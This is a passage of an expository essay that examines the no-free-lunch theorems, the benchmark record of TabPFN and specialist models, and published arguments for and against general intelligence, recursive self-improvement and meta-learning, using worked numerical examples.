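Ye and colleagues also tested TabPFN on tables much larger than those it had trained on. On 18 datasets with at least 2,000 features, its average rank among the main methods was 3.36, behind logistic regression, a simple linear method, at 2.27. On 18 datasets with more than a million cells, its average rank was 3.97, behind CatBoost at 1.89. Ye and colleagues suggest that TabPFN did worse because it had trained only on small and medium tables and because the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the table. Hollmann and colleagues themselves recommend other methods for larger datasets and for regression problems with many abrupt jumps.

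Later versions have eased these limits. According to the developer's own report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the current version handles a million rows and 6,000 features. Its strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark and beats the best conventional rival on 96% of the test splits. Prior Labs attributes part of the improvement to a generating program tuned towards wide tables, grouped data and columns with many categories. People made those changes to the prior after earlier versions did badly on such data.

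Results on clinical data are less favourable. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with the best of twelve conventional models on each of twelve tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. TabPFN did better on two tasks and worse on ten. Most of the differences were within 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of patients by risk. TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times that of the best conventional model. Of the 21 earlier comparisons listed in the paper, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured conventional models and seven had results that depended on the task.

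Choosing the best of twelve models after seeing their scores favors TabPFN's rivals, since one of them is likely to have scored well by luck. Some of the cohorts were also too large for TabPFN to use effectively. Shaktah and colleagues may still be right that artificial tables don't capture all the noise and variety of hospital records. However, the winning models were not designed specifically for medicine. On eleven of the twelve tasks, the best rival was a boosting method of the same general kind as CatBoost, and people use such methods in every field that has tables. The study therefore gives little reason to think that clinical data need their own learner.

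A harder test is whether a learner still works when conditions change. According to *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), earlier studies had mostly tested TabPFN in closed environments. The benchmark BeyondArena includes tests on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, and on data from a later period. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but that conventional neural networks, tuned for each dataset and combined, still do best on new groups, later periods and large tables.

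The cause is uncertain because many of the tables that test later periods are also large. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on both kinds of shift, although the developer's procedure for new groups differs slightly from the benchmark's. Even when the methods match, they may all do much worse than they would under unchanged conditions. Structure that many tables share may still change within one table when the hospital or the year changes.

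### Specialists and negative transfer

Two tasks can share structure and still interfere with each other, so that learning one makes a learner worse at the other. This is called negative transfer. Suppose one oven bakes better loaves as the baker turns the dial up, and another bakes worse ones. A learner that must fit a single straight line to both ovens will end up with a nearly flat line and predict badly for each. The conflict disappears if the learner is told which oven it is predicting for and can store a slope for each. This kind of negative transfer is caused by limited capacity or missing information, and it can happen even when both tasks are very simple.

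Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use negative transfer to argue for specialized systems. They cite a 2017 survey for the claim that tasks trained together can compete for a network's capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions, but they don't measure either effect. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures. AlphaFold's success shows that a specialist can be extremely good, but showing that specialization was the reason would require comparing it with a general system given similar data and computing power.

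Goldblum and colleagues ran a small comparison using two image networks. GoogLeNet is compact and does well on small datasets, while ViT is larger and more flexible and does well on large ones. They trained both on each dataset and averaged their outputs, with a penalty on the weight given to ViT. The table shows the percentage of test images each system classified correctly.

| System | CIFAR-10 (small) | CIFAR-100 (small) | ImageNet (large) |
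|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combined system matches the better network on two datasets and loses about three points on the third. With another large network in place of ViT, it loses nothing on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points on ImageNet. A system can therefore cover more tasks with very little loss of accuracy, although running two networks takes more computation than running one. All three datasets consist of photographs, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a system would lose by covering less similar tasks.

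TabPFN also provides evidence on both sides. When Hollmann and colleagues trained the 2025 version further on a set of sine curves, it predicted other sine curves more accurately, and the gain was larger when the two sets were more alike. But Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5, with no extra training on time series, beats the company's previous time-series model. Earlier versions also used separate networks for classification and regression, while TabPFN-3.5 trains one network for both and performs better. The new network has about four times as many parameters, so its greater capacity could be masking some negative transfer. These comparisons suggest that a general system can overtake an older specialist as it improves, but that further training on a narrow task may still make it better at that task.

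### Benchmarks as a selected sample

All these results come from datasets that somebody chose. To build TabArena, Erickson and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier studies and kept the 51 that met all their criteria, one of which was that practitioners would realistically want to solve the task. The 51 come from ten fields, most often business and finance, and have between 748 and 150,000 rows, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026).

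Choosing benchmark problems because people care about them doesn't weaken the case for a general learner, since those are the problems it should be good at. But people rarely publish a table in which nothing predicts the label, so benchmarks probably contain a smaller share of problems with no usable pattern than people face. If so, success on a benchmark overstates how often a learner will find structure it can use. Benchmark results could still be a fair guide to which of two learners is better, because neither would beat chance on a problem with no usable pattern.

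Goldblum and colleagues accept that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like, and they describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that real data and neural networks share a low-complexity structure, but object that any argument from past success assumes that future problems will resemble past ones. The measurements don't remove the need for that assumption, but they give anyone who accepts it good reason to expect one learner to work on many new tables, and less reason to expect the same of problems unlike any in the benchmarks.

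## The argument that no system can improve itself in general

The uniform average over all functions seems a poor reason to call general ability impossible if one network can predict well on tables from hospitals, shops and factories. Several writers have nevertheless used the no-free-lunch theorems, or an idea modelled on them, to argue against general intelligence or general self-improvement. Some conclude only that no system is best on all possible problems, which the theorems support. Others conclude that every gain brings a loss on other problems that matter, or that self-improvement soon reaches a ceiling. Both of these conclusions need premises that the theorems don't provide.

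### Five versions of the argument

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes the narrowest use of the theorems. He surveys the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. A program could attempt this by searching all possible programs up to a certain length and switching to one that it can prove is better. Yampolskiy cites the theorems against this kind of blind search, which has no information to narrow it down. He doesn't apply them to a system that uses scientific knowledge to design and test its own replacement. He also claims, without appealing to the theorems, that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in some areas always brings a loss in others. His shorter paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, makes the same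 two points.

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, went much further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (its opening is reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*). An intelligence explosion would occur if an AI system designed a better one, which designed a better one still, with ability rising faster and faster. Chollet wrote that the no-free-lunch theorem shows there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem, such as being an octopus or being human. He added that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised, and that when a system improves one of its parts, bottlenecks elsewhere always slow it down.

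The neuroscientist Erik Hoel published his version in the same year, and it now appears on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He accepts that the theorems cover all possibilities without weighting them by how likely they are, so he does not rely on the mathematics. He instead proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle", which says that adapting a brain or a network to one kind of problem handicaps it at others. His model is evolution, which produces endless specialised species but never a universal organism.

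Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, add that resources are limited. They argue that a system that spends a finite amount of energy on a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the share for each task then approaches zero. They therefore reject definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that require ability at every computable task. They propose aiming instead for a system that many people would still call general, one that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

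*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that calling a system generally intelligent is neither true nor false until someone specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. It cites the no-free-lunch theorems to show that there is no general learning independent of a distribution.

### Ability on all possible problems

Nobody in this debate claims that one system could be best on every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to drawing conclusions about the limits of AI from the theorem Chollet used, which he called a trivial statement that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. Finding the exact condition on the prior was not trivial, but Aaronson is right about Chollet's use of the theorem. Chollet's conclusion that there is no general intelligence follows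 from the theorem only if "general" means averaged evenly over every function, and people who hope for or fear a general AI don't use the word that way.

Majumdar proves his point by choosing one task at which the system succeeds and one at which it fails. The system counts as general under a distribution that always produces the first task, but not under one that always produces the second. The same reasoning would show that nobody is a good driver, because every driver would crash on some road. The proof shows that a claim of generality depends on a distribution of tasks, but not that every distribution is equally sensible. Once someone has chosen a distribution, Majumdar's framework defines self-improvement exactly. A new version is better if its expected performance under that distribution is higher for the same budget.

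Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy generality, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails on at most 5% of tasks, and a particular system fails on 1%. It remains general after any change that raises the probability of the tasks it fails by less than four percentage points.

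Majumdar's argument about self-improvement uses Rice's theorem rather than the no-free-lunch theorems. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Majumdar concludes that a system can't certify in general that its successors satisfy his definition of AGI, and that plans for self-improvement that rely on such certification are ill-posed. But a system doesn't need a procedure that works for every program in order to improve, because it can test the successor it has built. If it draws 10,000 tasks at random and the successor succeeds on 96% of them, the true success rate is almost certainly above 95%, provided that future tasks come from the same distribution. Majumdar accepts that a system may improve its measured performance.

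### From a fixed guess to a universal predictor

Chollet's critics still have to explain what "more general" means if no system is best at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses coins to explain this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

Suppose a predictor has to give a probability of heads before each flip of a coin that may be biased. A very specialised rule always gives 73%. Laplace's rule of succession uses the results of earlier flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so it starts at 50% and rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row. A third rule always gives 50%. The table shows the expected logarithmic loss of each rule, in bits, over 1,000 flips of three different coins.

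| Rule | Fair coin | 73% heads | 7% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 371 |

When the coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule loses only about 5 bits more than the rule designed for that coin, and when it lands heads 7% of the time, Laplace's rule loses about 1,400 bits fewer. A fair coin makes every sequence of flips equally likely, so the fair-coin column is also the average over all possible sequences. On that average, learning from the flips increases the loss by about 4 bits in 1,000. If we count wrong guesses instead, learning makes no difference, because every method is wrong half the time on average.

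Laplace's rule estimates only how often heads comes up. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails forever, the rule settles on a probability of one third and keeps losing about 0.92 bits per flip, while a person soon spots the pattern and then loses almost nothing. Solomonoff induction, the weighted average over all programs, would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can produce, again losing only a little on random data. Yudkowsky concludes that these predictors can be roughly ordered from less to more general by the range of structured worlds in which they do well.

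The ranking is only rough, since people may well be worse than Laplace's rule at estimating frequencies, and no computer can run the top method. It also concerns prediction, and simplicity helps much less in a blind search for a single target. But the ranking is enough to answer Chollet, because one method can do well in far more kinds of world than another and lose almost nothing in worlds without patterns.

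Yudkowsky uses the same coins to answer another of Chollet's examples. Chollet doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would learn to use eight limbs, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands and eyes. A built-in expectation can be fixed, like the rule that always gives 73%, or it can be a starting point that changes with evidence. A version of Laplace's rule that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted also gives 73% at first. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate is about 13%, and after 10,000 it is about 8%. The initial bias slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Chollet's example doesn't show which kind of expectation the brain has, and a person could in any case learn to steer a robot octopus from a console.

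### Losses on problems that matter

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a system's gains on some functions are balanced by losses on others, but those losses can all fall on functions that never come up. Showing that they fall on real problems would require evidence about brains, networks and machines.

Yampolskiy asks how we should compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. This is a difficulty for a system that has to rank its possible successors, but it doesn't show that every change involves such a trade-off. A program that was better at both games would be an improvement on either, and a program that gives the same answers in half the time isn't worse at anything. Yampolskiy himself lists faster solutions as a kind of improvement, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no change is strictly an improvement.

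As further evidence, Hoel notes that no single organism could resist heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, divide faster than any other bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, none of the game-playing programs studied by the researcher Julian Togelius did well across the whole range of games he tried. Hoel also cites the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to perform well on another.

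These examples set a very high standard, because a universal organism would have to beat every specialist at its own speciality. A self-improving system only has to beat its previous version on most of what it does. In the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, one reader objected that the theorems don't stop people being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader added that there may be a limit beyond which improving one ability worsens another, but people could be a long way below it. Similarly, repairing the door of an oven that leaks heat improves the bread and the cakes and also lowers the fuel bill. The baker has to choose between them only when there is no more waste to remove.

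*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Hoel and to a similar article by Kevin Kelly, gives reasons to think that human brains are well below any such limit. The post attributes many of our trade-offs to biology. Larger brains need more energy, give off more heat and have to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would allow faster communication, but ours are already close to the size at which random misfiring becomes a problem. Computers have different limits, and they could do without many abilities that our ancestors needed. The post adds that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, whereas we'd expect the opposite if improving one ability usually meant weakening another.

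That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that differences between people are not mainly trade-offs, but it doesn't show how far anyone is from the limit. The biological constraints are better evidence because several of them clearly have nothing to do with thinking.

Hoel replied that he accepts that some minds are better than others, but thinks that intelligence, like evolutionary fitness, has no highest peak. He compared a mind that does everything to a sledgehammer with a corkscrew strapped to it, and thought software couldn't escape the problem either. The reader answered that a key-copying machine can make any of an enormous number of keys without containing a separate machine for each. Likewise, a computer can play chess by running a chess program, without any circuits built for chess.

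Hoel also distinguishes superhuman intelligence from the nearly omniscient "superintelligence" that he considers impossible. This makes his position much easier to defend, but it leaves room for a system that improves until it is far better than people at most things. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he supposes for the sake of argument that a system is 100 times smarter than a human in every domain of human problem-solving. He argues that it still could not conquer the world, just as a brilliant chess player with only a king and pawns would lose to an ordinary player with a full set. This argument is about resources and power, and does not show a limit on how intelligent the system could become.

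### Whether the argument rules out human intelligence

Yudkowsky asks anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence why the same argument doesn't rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees. A human brain and a chimpanzee brain perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. Yet people have walked on the Moon, an environment evolution never prepared them for. Yudkowsky argues that they could do this because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for learning from experience to keep working. People would be helpless in a place where an electron's charge changed unpredictably from one measurement to the next.

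The comparison shows that two systems can be equal in the theorem's sense and still differ enormously in practical ability. It does not show that a system can create such a difference by rewriting itself, since the human brain came from evolution, not from chimpanzees redesigning themselves. Human culture is a closer parallel, because people built up their knowledge without a more advanced teacher. Chollet agrees that civilisation improves itself in this way. He denies only that better individual brains would greatly change the rate. That is a claim about bottlenecks, and the theorem cannot support it.

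LeCun and his co-authors avoid the objection by denying that human intelligence is general. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not very difficult to write. In their view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't see what they are unable to do.

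In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. As Goldfeder and colleagues report it, Hassabis and Musk hold that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun's side answers that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all functions.

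But the fraction is tiny for every physical system. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, so it can represent at most 2^n functions, while there are 2^1,000,000 ways to label a million inputs yes or no. A system with half a million bits has 500 times the memory of one with a thousand, yet both could represent almost none of these labellings. We can therefore learn very little from the fraction about how much better than people a system could be. Hassabis's point about Turing machines doesn't settle this either, because a person with pencil and paper could in principle follow any program but would finish very few in a lifetime. A self-improving system could also increase the time and memory available to it.

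### What limited resources add

Goldfeder and colleagues present their energy argument as another form of the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem takes no account of energy. If a system divides its energy evenly among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. The system could instead give half of its energy to the most common task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after that, and so on. Every task would then get some energy, and only the rare ones would get very little. An even division assumes, like the uniform prior, that every task matters equally.

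Different tasks can also require some of the same learning. Suppose that each of 100 tasks requires 50 units of energy for learning to read and reason, and half a unit for learning the task itself. A general system can learn all 100 tasks with 100 units, because it learns to read and reason only once, whereas 100 separate specialists would need 5,050 units. But a specialist that had all 100 units for one task could use the extra 49.5 to improve at it, and would probably do better at that task than the general system. Limited resources can therefore favour the specialist at its own task, to a degree that depends on how much the tasks have in common.

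Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it specialises internally, for instance by sending each problem to a dedicated part of itself. Such a system would still be general in what it could do, so their argument is more about how to build a general system than about whether anyone can build one.

Stuart Armstrong raises a more modest worry in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He dismisses the theorems as uninteresting here, since we need systems that do well in most environments, not all. But he asks whether generalising could be so hard that a generalist is always much weaker than a specialist that took the same effort to build.

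Armstrong gives a toy model in which a system has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose that systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised system is the most powerful. Suppose also that combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), because the two kinds of thinking interfere. The combination's power is 2,205, less than either specialist's. If the two specialists could work together without interference, they would reach (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

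The result depends almost entirely on how well the specialists combine, and Armstrong chose those numbers to show what is possible, not to describe real systems. He says that specialists combining well is one of the strongest replies to his own worry, and he is still convinced that general intelligence is possible. His question is still better than Chollet's argument from the theorem, because it can be answered with evidence.

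### Narrow systems in 2017 and general ones in 2026

Armstrong noted in 2014 that researchers had solved chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and some kinds of driving with narrow systems, while general ones had made little progress. He argued that this record should lower our estimate of how feasible general intelligence is. In 2017, Chollet similarly described the AI of the day as extremely specialised, which was fair for most systems at the time. His examples included playing Go and sorting images into 10,000 categories.

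That description no longer fits the leading systems. A single large language model can translate, write software, solve mathematical problems and answer questions about law or medicine. Majumdar interprets such models as performing well on the mix of tasks that people's prompts and benchmarks produce, and he doesn't accept this as evidence of generality independent of a task distribution. But that mix is far wider than playing Go or sorting images.

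A single one of these models can now do many kinds of task that used to need separate programs, which counts against Chollet's premise about what systems can do. By Armstrong's own reasoning, this record should raise the estimate that the earlier record lowered. It doesn't show that one system is best at everything, and some of the models contain specialised parts, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out. In a later note to his essay, Hoel accepts that individual systems now do well at many tasks without the kind of switching between modules he had described, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible.

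### How soon improvement would stop

The theorems compare algorithms after the same number of evaluations, so they place no limit on improvements in speed, cost or hardware. Suppose the baker has an afternoon to find a setting that scores 5, and every possible dial is equally likely. If she has time for three loaves, her chance of success is 49%. If she learns to bake twice as fast, she can try six, and her chance rises to 74%. She now does better on average over all possible dials, although her method of choosing settings is no better than before and no method could be. A system that reduces the time or computing power its evaluations need can improve in the same way, even by the standard of generality that Chollet used.

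Yampolskiy doesn't count buying more memory or faster processors as recursive self-improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself, but he would count inventing a faster kind of memory. He also gives several arguments for a limit that don't rely on the no-free-lunch theorems. Physics limits how fast any computer can run and how much it can store, and once a program plays a game such as checkers perfectly, it can't get any better. But Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from the physical limits, and that a system approaching them would seem superintelligent to us. Yudkowsky responds to a similar argument by pointing out that something can have a limit and still be too powerful to protect against.

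Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of how the program solved the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything the program might ever learn to do. By that definition, a newborn who could later learn French can already speak it. A program that needs ten years of rewriting to solve its first problem of some kind, but only a minute for each one after that, has improved in any ordinary sense of the word.

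A more substantial argument, which Yampolskiy takes from Matt Mahoney, concerns information. Anyone who has the first version of a self-improving program can recreate the nth version by running it, so a description of the nth version needs only the first version and the number n. After a million rewrites, n adds only about 20 bits. Mahoney's result implies that a program gains very little knowledge, in this sense, by rewriting itself without outside data. But ability can grow much more than description length. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and Yudkowsky notes that it reached a vastly superhuman level in three days. Go is one narrow task with simple rules, so this doesn't show that a system could do the same in science, where it also needs facts about the world.

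How soon self-improvement slows down depends on how much each gain helps with the next. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy summarises, assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design the next system. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth is 117 times as capable as the original. If each gain is only half as large as the one before, starting from 10%, the total improvement never exceeds 22%. Yampolskiy describes something like the second case in programs that make other programs faster. When such a program optimises its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing. We can't tell from the no-free-lunch theorems which case a given system is in.

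Chollet expects slow progress because he thinks other parts of the process always become bottlenecks. He cites science as the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI and claims that its progress has been roughly linear, despite the growing resources it uses. His critics disagree about whether it has been linear. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, including the point that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence on history. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use each advance to make others. Quantum physics, for example, leads to better computers, which then help with physics. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human institutions and doesn't expect a single AI system to have the same problem.

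Yudkowsky also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially although it depends on many inputs, any of which might have held it back. This is a good reply to the claim that bottlenecks rule out exponential growth, but growth of a few per cent a year is not much evidence for an explosion. His own guesses, which nobody has checked by measurement, allow for large bottlenecks. He suggests that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up progress by a factor of only 50, and that processors 1,000 times as fast might speed it up by 5 at most.

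## Whether a learner can learn which problems to expect

A system that starts with a poor prior over problems might correct it from experience. It could record the problems it meets, work out which kinds are common, and rewrite its methods to suit them. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. If meta-learning worked from any starting point, nobody would need to give the system the right inductive bias.

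### Past problems under a uniform prior

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting proof for supervised learning applies here too. Suppose a learner faces N problems, each of them one of the k^n possible functions from n inputs to k labels, and sees each function in full after finishing with it. The sequence of problems is itself a function that assigns a problem to each number from 1 to N, so predicting the next problem is an ordinary supervised learning task. After m problems, k^((N−m)n) sequences fit what the learner has seen, and each possible function comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. If all sequences are equally likely, past problems carry no information about the next one.

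Suppose the baker has fully explored three ovens, and all three had smooth dials. If every sequence of ovens is equally likely, her fourth oven has a one in 248 chance of being smooth, the same as before she explored any.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether evolution can learn which problems to expect without an initial bias. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Every day the creatures face one number x, and only those whose function maps x to itself survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the first population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one in 19 survives a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection changes the population exactly as Bayes' rule changes a prior, so it cannot supply a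 bias that the first population lacked. The earliest microbes can hardly have known much, but Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution still began with a bias, because molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

Wolpert makes a similar point about track records. In his example, Professors Smith and Jones each choose a search algorithm for every objective function they receive, and a learner predicts which of them will do better on the next function. One learner always picks the professor who has won more often so far, and another picks the one who has lost more often. The two learners have the same average accuracy over all the ways of assigning winners to functions, even if Jones always chooses random search.

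If each professor always uses the same algorithm, those algorithms determine who wins on each function, so most of the assignments of winners in Wolpert's average are impossible. A slightly different version of his conclusion still holds. If the next function is equally likely to be any function, Smith's expected lead on it is zero, no matter how often he has won.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the same regress for any formal model: choosing a procedure to judge whether the model is adequate raises the question of whether that procedure is adequate.

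### An average over all priors

Wolpert's theorem about averaging over all priors P(f) seems to rule out another response to the no-free-lunch argument, that a learner could discover P(f) without knowing it in advance. For a single problem, averaging over all priors is equivalent to using a uniform prior, so all algorithms perform equally well on average.

The result is different for several problems that come from the same unknown prior. Suppose the only possible functions are f and g, and the prior gives f a probability p that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the first two problems are both f is the average of p², which is 1/3. It would be 1/4 if every sequence of problems were equally likely. A learner that has seen f once should therefore expect f again with probability 2/3. Wolpert's theorem compares algorithms on one problem at a time, so it doesn't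 rule out this kind of learning.

But learning is extremely slow when there are many possible functions. If the baker gives equal weight to every prior over dials, then after s ovens, all of them smooth, the probability that the next is smooth is (39,371 + s)/(9,765,625 + s). This reaches one half only after about 9.7 million smooth ovens. To learn at a useful speed, she has to start out favoring particular kinds of regularity.

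### How little initial bias is needed

The preference can be very weak. Suppose a forecaster gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads and the rest to fair, independent flips. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads". After 10 heads its probability is only 0.1%, but after 20 it is 51% and after 30 it is 99.9%.

If the coin always lands heads, the forecaster's total logarithmic loss is about 20 bits, even if the flips never end. Someone certain that the flips are fair loses 1 bit on every flip. If the flips are fair, the forecaster's total extra loss is log₂(1/0.999999), or about 0.0000014 bits. The regret bound for weighted averages guarantees both figures.

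The same arithmetic applies to whole problems. Suppose the baker assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that every oven has a smooth dial, with all smooth dials equally likely, and the remaining probability to the uniform prior. The hypothesis has a probability of 94% after three ovens with smooth dials and 99.97% after four. In the toy model of evolution, suppose one creature in a million returns x for every x and the others are a uniform sample. The creatures that always return x make up 0.7% of the survivors after three days, 71% after five and 98% after six.

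Even if "always heads" starts with a probability of only one in a trillion, it reaches 52% after 40 heads. A learner can therefore divide a small amount of probability among a huge number of regularities and still find the right one fairly quickly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends general learning on this basis. It argues that Solomonoff induction, which gives some weight to every program, needs to assume only that the environment has structure of some kind.

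The direction of the bias still matters. Suppose the forecaster also gives two chances in a million to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 20 times and then tails forever. After 20 heads, the probability of another head is only 37%. The first 20 flips fit this hypothesis and the always-heads hypothesis equally well, so the preference between them comes entirely from the initial weights. One more head would refute the hypothesis that the coin switches after 20 flips, but the forecaster could have included others that switch to tails at flip 22, 23 or later.

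The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues is therefore an obstacle only for a learner that is almost completely certain that its problems have nothing in common, because such a learner cannot discover that it is wrong. A learner with even slight doubts can discover that its problems do have something in common, with almost no loss, provided it gave some weight to the regularity that actually occurs.

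### Schmidhuber's self-rewriting programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applies this kind of reasoning to a program that can change any part of its own code, including the part that decides on changes, once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility. He argues that the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out universal problem solvers, because the theorems concern problems drawn independently from a uniform distribution on a finite set.

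Schmidhuber gives his reasons in an earlier paper, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. He accepts that most pairs of possible programs share no information, so knowing one usually doesn't help in finding the other. But he argues that the problems people meet in succession tend to be closely related. Teachers set increasingly hard tasks with similar solutions, and someone improving a design usually tries to beat the best version so far under the same conditions.

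This is a good reason to expect experience to help, but Schmidhuber understates the scope of the theorems. The search theorem also holds for every block-uniform prior, including some very uneven ones. He adds that a uniform distribution makes no sense on an infinite set such as the whole numbers. That is true of the whole numbers, but fair coin flips define a uniform distribution over infinite sequences of bits, under which earlier bits don't help predict later ones.

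The earlier paper also describes a test of the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which searches through programs and gives each a share of computing time that depends on its prior probability. When OOPS solves a task, it stores the solution. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program. It spends the other half on new programs, so it can still search for a solution if the earlier ones turn out to be useless.

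Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Starting from scratch, OOPS could not solve puzzles with more than three disks within a week on a personal computer. He then trained it on a simpler series of tasks, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30, which took about 0.3 days. Within another two or three days, OOPS found a program that solved every Hanoi puzzle up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves.

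The new program began with a short piece of code that raised the probability of certain instructions from the old solution, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. The program didn't reuse the old solution as a component. The bias OOPS learned from one kind of task therefore helped it with another that looked quite different.

But Schmidhuber chose the training tasks to teach the program about recursion, which is also needed to solve the Hanoi puzzle, and raised the initial probability of some useful instructions by hand. OOPS does not invent easier practice tasks for itself, and he warns that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. The experiment shows that a program can transfer what it learns between related tasks, but a person had already worked out that the tasks were related.

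A Gödel machine's initial bias is in its axioms, which include assumptions about the environment. For example, an axiom might state that hard-to-compute environments are unlikely. If the axioms were consistent but instead made every objective function equally likely, the machine could never prove that a rewrite would choose better untried points. It could still prove that a faster version of itself was worth having. Whatever its axioms, a Gödel machine cannot make an improvement whose value it cannot prove.

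### Baxter's model of learning a bias

Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) analyzes mathematically how much experience a learner needs before it can rely on a bias it has learned. In this model, an environment is a fixed probability distribution over tasks, and each task is a distribution over labelled examples. The learner receives n tasks, drawn independently from the environment, and m independent examples from each task.

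The learner also starts with a collection of hypothesis classes, each representing a possible bias. For each class, it finds the function that best fits each task's examples and averages the training errors over the n tasks. It keeps the class with the lowest average. Baxter proves that if n and m are large enough relative to the richness of the collection, a class that does well on the sampled tasks will very probably contain good functions for new tasks from the same environment.

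A learner may also need fewer examples of each task when the tasks are related. If all the tasks depend on the same features of the input, the learner can use examples from every task to learn those features. With enough tasks, each one needs little more data than if the learner had known the features from the start.

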